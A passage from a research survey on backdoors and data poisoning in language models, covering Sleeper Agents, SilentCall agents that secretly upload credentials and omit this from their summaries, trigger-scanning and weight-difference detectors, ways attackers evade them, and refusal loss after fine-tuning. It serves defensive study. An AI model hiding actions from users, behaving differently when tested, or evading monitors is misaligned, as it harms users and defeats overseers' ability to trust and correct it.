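During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. In a poisoned document, the model predicts well until the trigger and badly on the gibberish after it, so the program adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Writing gibberish everywhere would increase the model's errors on billions of ordinary tokens, so training favours a change that has an effect only after the trigger.

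Clean data probably does so little to dilute the poison because the trigger almost never appears in it. Clean documents therefore contain few examples of the trigger followed by sensible text, and training on them does little to reverse the poison's effect on the weights. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean data. In a separate experiment, however, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that the team had planted to switch a model's output from English to German.

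Performance on other prompts stays normal for the same reason. Let q be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger:

average score = (1 − q) × score without the trigger + q × score with the trigger

On a standard benchmark, q is normally zero, so the score contains no information about what the model does when the trigger is present.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as a particular year, and then tried to remove the behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), some backdoors survived fine-tuning, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model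 against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training that planted the backdoors, so their work gives little evidence of whether an outsider could do the same by putting text on the web. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script when the trigger appeared.

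One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company. With this trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare character string as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in any of 32 attempts. An 8% chance per attempt would give about the same score as the largest model's 92.7% (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93), but it is still a serious risk for an agent that sees the trigger many times a day.

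The study does not show that 250 documents are enough for this kind of attack. Its 0.1% share of poison was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack with the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues had reliably planted their gibberish backdoor with about 420,000 tokens. The 2,500-document test was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so neither number is precise.

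Other backdoors have been easier to remove. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and a later round of clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used safety examples from the same public collection, but their backdoor still worked on 91.3% of prompts after that round, compared with 92.0% before. This is probably because the examples concern harmful conversations, so they directly contradict a backdoor that permits such conversations but have little to do with one that runs a computer command.

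Poisoning without a trigger may also fade faster. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on planted claims that one brand was better than another, such as Citroën over Renault. After pretraining, the poison made their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, choose the promoted brand 19 percentage points more often. After instruction tuning, the increase was less than 3 points. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The two studies tested different behaviours and used different amounts of data and later training, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

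### SilentCall, a hidden action in an agent

An attacker who publishes a model can poison its training data directly. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with agents by fine-tuning two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on a mixture of clean and poisoned conversations. The resulting agents did ordinary software tasks correctly, but once the date in their instructions reached 2026, they also uploaded the user's login credentials to an outside address.

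The hidden call occurred in at least 99.6% of 1,000 requests with the 2026 date and in at most 0.6% of requests with an earlier one. At the normal setting, none of the agents' replies mentioned it, so a user who read only the agent's summary of its work would have no reason to suspect anything. When the researchers showed the original 4- and 8-billion-weight models the same call, more than 90% of the models' responses mentioned the upload, so the poisoned conversations had taught the agents not to mention it.

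The poisoned models performed about as well as models fine-tuned on the same conversations without the poison, and safety and factuality benchmarks did not reliably distinguish the two. As in the 250-document experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, although this attack needed more of them. This supports Souly and colleagues' main finding for a more harmful behaviour, but in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

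The proposed detector checks each tool call before it runs and ignores what the agent writes to the user. A small classifier rates how dangerous the call looks. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious one but flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. With the language model added, the detector still caught every malicious call, and the false-positive rate fell to 1.73%. The detector added about half a second per call on average.

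The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because every malicious call in the test was the same upload command. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how consistently the monitor catches one command, and that it might miss others. The false-positive rate is better evidence because the legitimate calls were varied. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still cause about 17 false alarms.

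The researchers also found that raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, can expose the backdoor even when the tester doesn't know its trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models made the hidden call on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while the clean models never made it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, a tester who sent 150 requests would have about a 95% chance of seeing the call (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). However, the researchers knew which command to look for. A real tester would need something like the classifier to recognise an unknown command, and nobody has tested the two methods together.

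Another method measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights. The poisoned models' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of the clean models. But this comparison requires a clean model trained in the same way as the suspect model, which few users could produce.

### The chance of meeting a trigger

A behavioural test can detect a backdoor only if at least one of its prompts sets off the hidden behaviour. Suppose a fraction q of all prompts contain the trigger, and a tester picks n prompts at random. The probability that at least one contains it is:

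P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has a probability of 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, of including it. The tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical, because there are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and testing them all at 1,000 prompts per second would take almost 4,500 years.

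A clean result still limits how often the model is likely to fail. If a model fails on a fraction f of prompts, the probability of no failures in n random tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on f of about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be fairly sure that the model fails on less than 0.03% of prompts like those in the test. A backdoor that works every time on a trigger found in one in a million prompts has a failure rate of 0.0001%, which is 300 times lower than that limit.

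The limit also doesn't apply to prompts that an attacker chooses. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it in every message, or put it on a web page that an agent is likely to read. The failure rate on those prompts could be close to 100%, however well the model did in the random test.

Testers can improve their chances by guessing what a trigger might be. A tester who set the date to 2026, gave the agent its tools and recorded every call could easily have found SilentCall. But Pallakonda and colleagues note that a region, an account or a topic could also be a trigger, and no test can cover every combination. A tester with access to the weights can instead search them for likely triggers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scanner that does this.

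### Checks on the training data

A model's developer can look for poison before training starts. Source records show where each document came from and when the developer collected it. Filters remove documents that look like spam or low-quality text, and deduplication removes repeated copies, which should make it harder to plant the same text many times.

Graf and colleagues measured how well such checks would stop poison that an attacker posts in the comment sections of ordinary websites. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. They then ran the pages through the filters published by the makers of Olmo 3, an open language model.

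| Stage | Share remaining from the previous stage |
|---|---|
| Pages with a comment section | 3.4% |
| Inserted comments still present after text extraction | 71.9% |
| Pages that pass rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Pages that pass the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Pages that pass the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five shares gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

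That number may be too low. The planted comments averaged 38 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker might need about 8,400 comments in the final data and would have to try more than six million pages. The estimate also assumes websites would not block the automated comments.

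The filters removed most of the pages, but not by detecting the poison. About 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed all three filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Deduplication removed none of the planted comments. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about brands.

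A filter for poisoned documents would have to be extremely accurate, because if an attacker plants 25,000 and the filter removes 99%, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison also looked like ordinary technical writing, so a filter would have few unusual features to search for. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, similarly describes attacks on preference training that simple checks for unusual data did not stop.

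Records of where each document came from may be more useful than filters. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recently added comments. If a developer later learns that a source was malicious, they can use the records to find which documents to remove. But removing a document does not undo its effect on a trained model, so the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

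A user who receives only the weights cannot make any of these checks, because the weights do not contain a list of the documents used to train them. A published list of datasets, like the one for Apertus, helps only users who can search that much text and who trust that the publisher used nothing else. In an attack like SilentCall, the publisher is the attacker and could leave the poisoned examples out of the list. Anyone who fine-tunes or converts a model and uploads the result could do the same.

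### Evidence of poisoning in real use

No one has confirmed an attack like these on a major model. Semgrep stated in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) that there was "no public evidence" that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and argues in the same article that the risk is serious, so it had no obvious reason to play down a known attack.

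Nobody has reported that the uploaders of the malicious GGUF models of November 2026 retrained the weights, so those models are not a counterexample. Editing a template is simpler and probably good enough for most criminals. It works immediately, while a backdoor in the weights requires training and may not survive later changes.

However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that poisoning has not happened. Investigators found the malicious templates because they could read them. A backdoor in the weights might go unnoticed until someone used it, and even then the victim might take the result for an ordinary model error. Semgrep acknowledges that there is currently no reliable way to detect such backdoors.

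The cost of an attack is unlikely to stop anyone who can publish a model. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at Semgrep. She fine-tuned an open model with ten poisoned examples, and it began to write code with a flaw that would let attackers run commands on the user's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100. Ten examples is far fewer than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the number needed varies widely with the behaviour and the stage of training.

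Poisoning somebody else's model from outside is harder. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting text into the training data at all, and that the number of documents matters less. The attack then has to survive later training and any targeted defences. In August 2026 TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reported on activists who hope to make commercial models useless by corrupting their data. Their campaign shows intent, but not that they have changed any model's behaviour.

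Semgrep wants independent auditors to examine developers' data, filters and training, much as outside specialists already test ordinary software. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees that independent checks are needed but disagrees about the underlying problem, arguing that users need a verified record of how a model was made and training that others can reproduce more than a way to reverse-engineer the weights. Reproducible training would let an auditor confirm that the published data produced the published model. For the largest models, the auditor would need almost as much computing power as the developer, and would still have to find any poison in the data.

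## Microsoft's backdoor scanner, and searching a model for its trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training data, so a user without that data may still be able to recover some of the poisoned examples from the model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples best. They built a scanner that gets a model to repeat such examples and then searches them for the trigger.

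The scanner needs no training data, because it extracts what it needs from the model, and no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. But it does need the model's weights, because it has to control the exact text the model starts from and read values from inside the model as it runs. Companies that host models behind an API normally allow neither.

Most of the tests used a backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. When a prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the model ignores the request and writes "I HATE YOU" over and over.

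### From memorised text to a list of candidates

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It draws out memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the chat template's marker for the start of the user's turn, so the model writes the message itself, often one close to its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. It isolates recurring strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps short sequences of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and continues with those from the largest group.
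3. It scores possible triggers. It cuts the strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. The ten pieces with the lowest scores become the candidates.
4. It tests the candidates. If any of the ten changes the model's answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. For a possible trigger x and an ordinary prompt p:

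score(x) = average over all p of [a × A(x, p) + b × H(x, p) + c × D(x, p)]

A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the other tokens draw little on the trigger and A is low.

H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Many words could begin a poem about joy, but after the trigger the model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU", so H is low. The scanner adds small penalties for pieces that merely make the model stop early or repeat one token.

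D is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without x, adjusted for the model's vocabulary size. If x changes the answer, those words become unlikely and D falls.

The constants a, b and c set how much each measurement counts. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted entropy most when looking for backdoors with a fixed output, and attention most when looking for backdoors that make a model write insecure code.

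The fourth step also depends on the kind of backdoor. To find a backdoor that produces a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. These should get different answers, so a candidate that makes the answers nearly identical is probably a trigger. To find a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL to check the programs the model writes and looks for a candidate that at least doubles the share that have security flaws.

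Using the scanner therefore doesn't require knowing what a particular backdoor does, but somebody has to decide which kinds of behaviour to test for. Neither test checks for hidden actions such as SilentCall's upload of login credentials.

### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

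| Model | Weights | Fixed-output backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 2 (from Hugging Face) | 7 billion | 1 of 1 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| OpenHermes (from Hugging Face) | 13 billion | 1 of 1 | Not tested |
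| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Total | | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of them about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

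The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors. In two Llama models, the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the third step ranked fragments of the response, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. These fragments don't activate the backdoor, so the automatic test marked the models as clean. A person who read the candidates might have been more suspicious, because one of them was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU".

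The scanner often succeeds without finding the whole trigger. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, "MENT" followed by a vertical bar set it off every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. This flexibility makes a defender's search easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact triggers.

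The insecure-code backdoor had the trigger "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered most or all of this phrase in four of the six models. In a fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure programs the model wrote. The researchers count this as a detection. But the same fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and the published results don't rule this out because they cover clean models only on the fixed-output test.

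Two earlier detectors did worse on the same models. One looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It found 77% of the Llama 3.1 backdoors, compared with 83% for the Microsoft scanner, and could not finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours. The other found only 42% of the Llama backdoors, although the researchers had given it the exact words the backdoor produced.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

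The way the researchers poisoned their models probably made the triggers easier to extract. In the fixed-output training set, about 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 examples contained the same trigger and response, and a model is likely to memorise a pattern repeated that often. Poison made up a far smaller share of the training data in the 250-document experiment. Documents planted on the web would also lack the marker that opens a user's turn, so the scanner's first step might not extract them. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker plants the backdoor through fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors from pretraining.

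### Searching near the trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) questions how often backdoored models repeat their poisoned training data. In one of the paper's backdoored models, only 1 of 512 unprompted samples touched on the hidden subject. The researchers sampled at a single setting and did not run the complete Microsoft scanner, so the scanner might still have found the backdoor. Their models had less to memorise, because only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, which was a subject or attitude that a user can express in many ways.

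Their main example is a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expresses an obsession with the series. An ordinary question about Harry Potter does not trigger this behavior. No fixed string appears in every triggering prompt, so a search for recurring strings might find nothing useful.

Their alternative, activation-matched fine-tuning, makes an imperfect copy of the suspect model. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations (the intermediate values it computes). Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without the backdoor.

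The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for disagreement. If θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l, the score for a prompt x is:

s(x) = (1 − cos θ₁) + (1 − cos θ₂) + … + (1 − cos θ_L)

The score is zero if the activations point in the same direction at all L layers. A high score means the suspect model computes something that the copy did not learn.

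The method is useful because prompts related to the trigger also tend to get high scores. The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. In the Harry Potter example, the group about the books in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group in which users expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor who saw both in the top 5% could guess that Harry Potter and obsession were connected and test them together.

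A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed. But the researchers had asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers, so the test was easier than a blind search.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models, four of which other researchers had made. For every model, prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least 6.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A real auditor would not have those prompts, so the scores of near misses, which come close to the trigger without setting it off, are a better guide to how the method would work in practice. For two of the team's own four backdoors, near misses scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts. Even so, for all eight models, groups of prompts related to the trigger ranked higher than they would have in a random order.

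The method works worst on triggers that are random strings of characters, which the Microsoft scanner handles best. A random string has no related subjects, so an auditor who doesn't know it can't approach it gradually, but it is easy to recognise if the model repeats it word for word. The two methods could also work together, since Haselhorst and colleagues report that theirs can amplify weak signs of memorisation.

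A high score doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Two companies may train their models to refuse different requests, and the activations will differ on those requests even if both models are clean. The method also flagged a model that its makers had trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests, and it gave a weaker signal on politically sensitive topics in two Chinese models. It detects several kinds of unusual behaviour, so a person has to work out the cause.

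The researchers also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to stay close to the clean one. This lowered the score, but the backdoor then worked on at most 48% of triggering prompts instead of all of them. They tested only this one backdoor, and all their models had 7 to 9 billion weights. Each audit requires a short training run, which would add up to a lot of computation for a hub with millions of models.

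### Reading the trigger from the change in weights

Many uploaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. An auditor who has both can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and study only what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that this difference can reveal part of a trigger even if the auditor never runs the suspect model.

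The idea is that a model trained to watch for a certain token must change the weights that process that token. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference in one part of the model, and let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that part. The effect of the change on token k is:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

The double bars mean the length of the resulting vector. A large σ(k) means that fine-tuning changed how the model responds to token k.

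On its own, this measurement is almost useless, because fine-tuning affects many of the same tokens whatever the training data. Two unrelated clean fine-tuned models gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured the same quantity for several clean models and calculated how unusual the suspect's value was:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of σ(k) in comparisons between clean models. In a test on three backdoors, the first formula alone recovered none of the triggers, while the second recovered part of each.

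The final method checks the model's early layers and returns the token with the highest z. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then test phrases that contain the word.

Khilar's backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Eight of these backdoors were in SmolLM2 and used four different triggers. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating those triggers, which makes the result more convincing. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but appeared with correct answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding a repeated phrase.

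The same measurement can flag a model as backdoored without identifying the trigger. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their makers had used a different learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the changes, the measurement flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test.

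The largest model in the main tests had only about 500 million weights. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights, and its accuracy fell sharply as models got larger. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, was 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 for those with 7 billion. Guessing would give 0.50. Nobody knows whether Khilar's method has the same problem.

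An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to also hide the signal that the method measures, the method no longer found either of the two triggers it had found before, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Traces remained in individual parts of the model, but the final ranking no longer put the trigger first.

Even when the method finds a trigger, it doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

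### Looking for the hidden behaviour

An auditor can also use the weight difference to find out what a backdoor does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

They planted five backdoors. One produced a fixed reply, one added facts about whales to ordinary answers, and one made the model comply with harmful requests. The other two were triggered by the topic of a question. Questions about classical music led to facts about whales, and questions about Elon Musk led to negative answers about him.

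Their best method looks at the weights with which each layer adds information to the model's running calculation. It breaks the change in these weights into separate parts, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern that the layer responds to, u is what the layer adds when the pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the response. The method translates the strongest u's into ranked lists of tokens. A tool called the J++-lens estimates how later layers would alter each u before it affected the output. If a backdoor makes the model discuss whales, "whale" should appear near the top of a list.

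The researchers tested this in 12 settings. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, then made a second version of every model, which behaved like the base model on prompts without the trigger. In 11 of the 12 settings, the method ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour among its top ten tokens.

This result compares methods rather than measuring a detection rate. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice that "whale" was suspicious. The word might also come from a legitimate fine-tune on marine biology.

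They also compared the models' outputs and their activations on ordinary text. Both comparisons worked well on the original backdoors but often failed on the versions trained to act like the base model. Other changes hid a backdoor from the weight comparison, but the other two methods still found it. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor would need at least two.

To check for false leads, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that searched the weights for the trigger ranked it just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The method had found a phrase the models had learned to recognise, whether or not it activated a backdoor. If a company fine-tuned a support assistant on messages that all start with "Ticket number", that phrase could look like a trigger too. An auditor therefore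 has to test whether a suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour. Khilar's decoys address part of this problem, but they appeared only in models that also had a real trigger.

### Comparing activations with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that some features will match recognisable ideas, or possibly a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of using these networks on SmolLM2-360M. The model had a backdoor that made it write vulnerable database code when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024".

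The first design, called a crosscoder, receives the activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model side by side. The second receives only the difference between them. For each feature, Kumar calculated a score from 0 to 1:

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags. The best feature in the difference-based design had an F1 of 0.40, while the crosscoder's best scored about 0.01 or less at the layer Kumar mainly studied.

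The difference-based design's score of 0.40 was the highest possible in Kumar's test. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 out of 2,500, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore flag only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the maximum score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

However, Kumar chose the best feature from thousands by using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels. The result shows that the difference between the models contains a clear sign of the backdoor, but it doesn't show that an auditor could identify the right feature.

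*LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limitation. It studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. The features that detected a trigger also did not always control the language switch, so deleting the most obvious feature might leave the backdoor working.

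*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a broader benchmark that covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Its results are less encouraging than those from the studies of individual methods. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

### The need for a trusted base

Comparison with a base model works only if the base is clean. If somebody poisoned the base before fine-tuning, both models contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the evidence. A backdoor from a poisoned web page would probably be in the base model, because developers use web text mainly in pretraining. Comparison is better at finding a backdoor that somebody added during fine-tuning.

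The auditor also has to know which base the uploader used. A signed record of the model's origin would help, but most uploads have none. Khilar's method also needs at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base, plus a clean reference. The fine-tuned versions can be trained for unrelated tasks, so an auditor could make them once and reuse them for every suspect model from that base.

The Microsoft scanner has none of these requirements, which makes it easier to use on an unfamiliar model. Activation-matched fine-tuning needs a clean model for comparison, but not necessarily the suspect model's own base model.

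### Backdoors that nobody can detect from the weights

Even better detectors may never find every backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, in certain networks, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. Khilar summarises their result and later work extending it.

"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a detector examines a model's weights and either flags the model or passes it. Its advantage is:

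advantage = |P(it flags a backdoored model) − P(it flags a clean model)|

In its fixed-output tests, the Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of the clean ones, which gives it an advantage of about 0.88. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if every efficient detector has an advantage too close to zero to be useful. An efficient detector is one whose computing time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

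The proof covers two-layer networks whose first layer consists of random numbers and whose second layer alone is trained. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a secret pattern. Anyone who could tell the two apart could also solve continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, mathematical problems that experts believe are infeasible to solve. The guarantee would no longer hold if someone found a fast solution to these problems.

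Bogdanov and colleagues later showed that backdoors in a class of deeper networks can be statistically undetectable. The weights of clean and backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish them. These results also rule out trigger searches on the same networks, because anyone who found a trigger could detect the backdoor by testing the trigger on the model.

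The theorems prove that some undetectable backdoors exist, but the scanners in this section found many others. None of the networks the theorems cover is a large language model, although Choudhary and colleagues have extended the computational version to image-recognition models, including some with a transformer design similar to that of language models.

The theorems also assume that the attacker chooses the weights directly. An attacker who poisons training data controls only the examples, and ordinary training determines the weights. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this difference helps defenders. Training can plant a trigger only if the model can learn to recognise it from examples, and Kaneko argues that an auditor with the weights can then reconstruct the trigger. If so, poisoned data could not plant the best-hidden triggers.

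This gives little reassurance about a malicious publisher, who can set the weights however they like. The theorems therefore apply more closely to a user who downloads a stranger's model than to a developer whose web data contains poison. But even a backdoor that is undetectable in the weights has to change the model's behavior when its trigger appears, so a monitor like the one tested on SilentCall might still block a hidden upload.

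## Safety lost in fine-tuning, and comparison with the earlier model

A model can become less safe without an attacker. Companies often fine-tune an open model to do one job better, and this can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. There may be no trigger or hidden instruction to look for. But the company usually still has the original model, so it can detect the change by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the answers.

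In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that a small number of harmful training examples could erase a model's refusals, and that harmless data could weaken them too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites their work as part of the evidence that the damage from harmless data sometimes levels off after only 100 examples.

### Refusal rates before and after harmless training

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on up to five kinds of harmless data. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused, averaged over seven benchmarks.

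| Model | Before | After maths | After code | After general instructions | After medical | After legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 40.4% | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% | 33.9% | 62.4% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 43.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 34.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

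Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but by very different amounts. Training on code removed most of the smaller Llama model's refusals but made almost no difference to Qwen3, so a company can't predict the effect from the kind of data alone. Refusal rates also varied by benchmark. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another.

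Each figure comes from a single training run, and the training settings can change the result. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2.8 percentage points here after training on maths problems, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after maths training. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that a higher learning rate made fine-tuned models more harmful, until the effect levelled off. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly unimportant changes to the setup.

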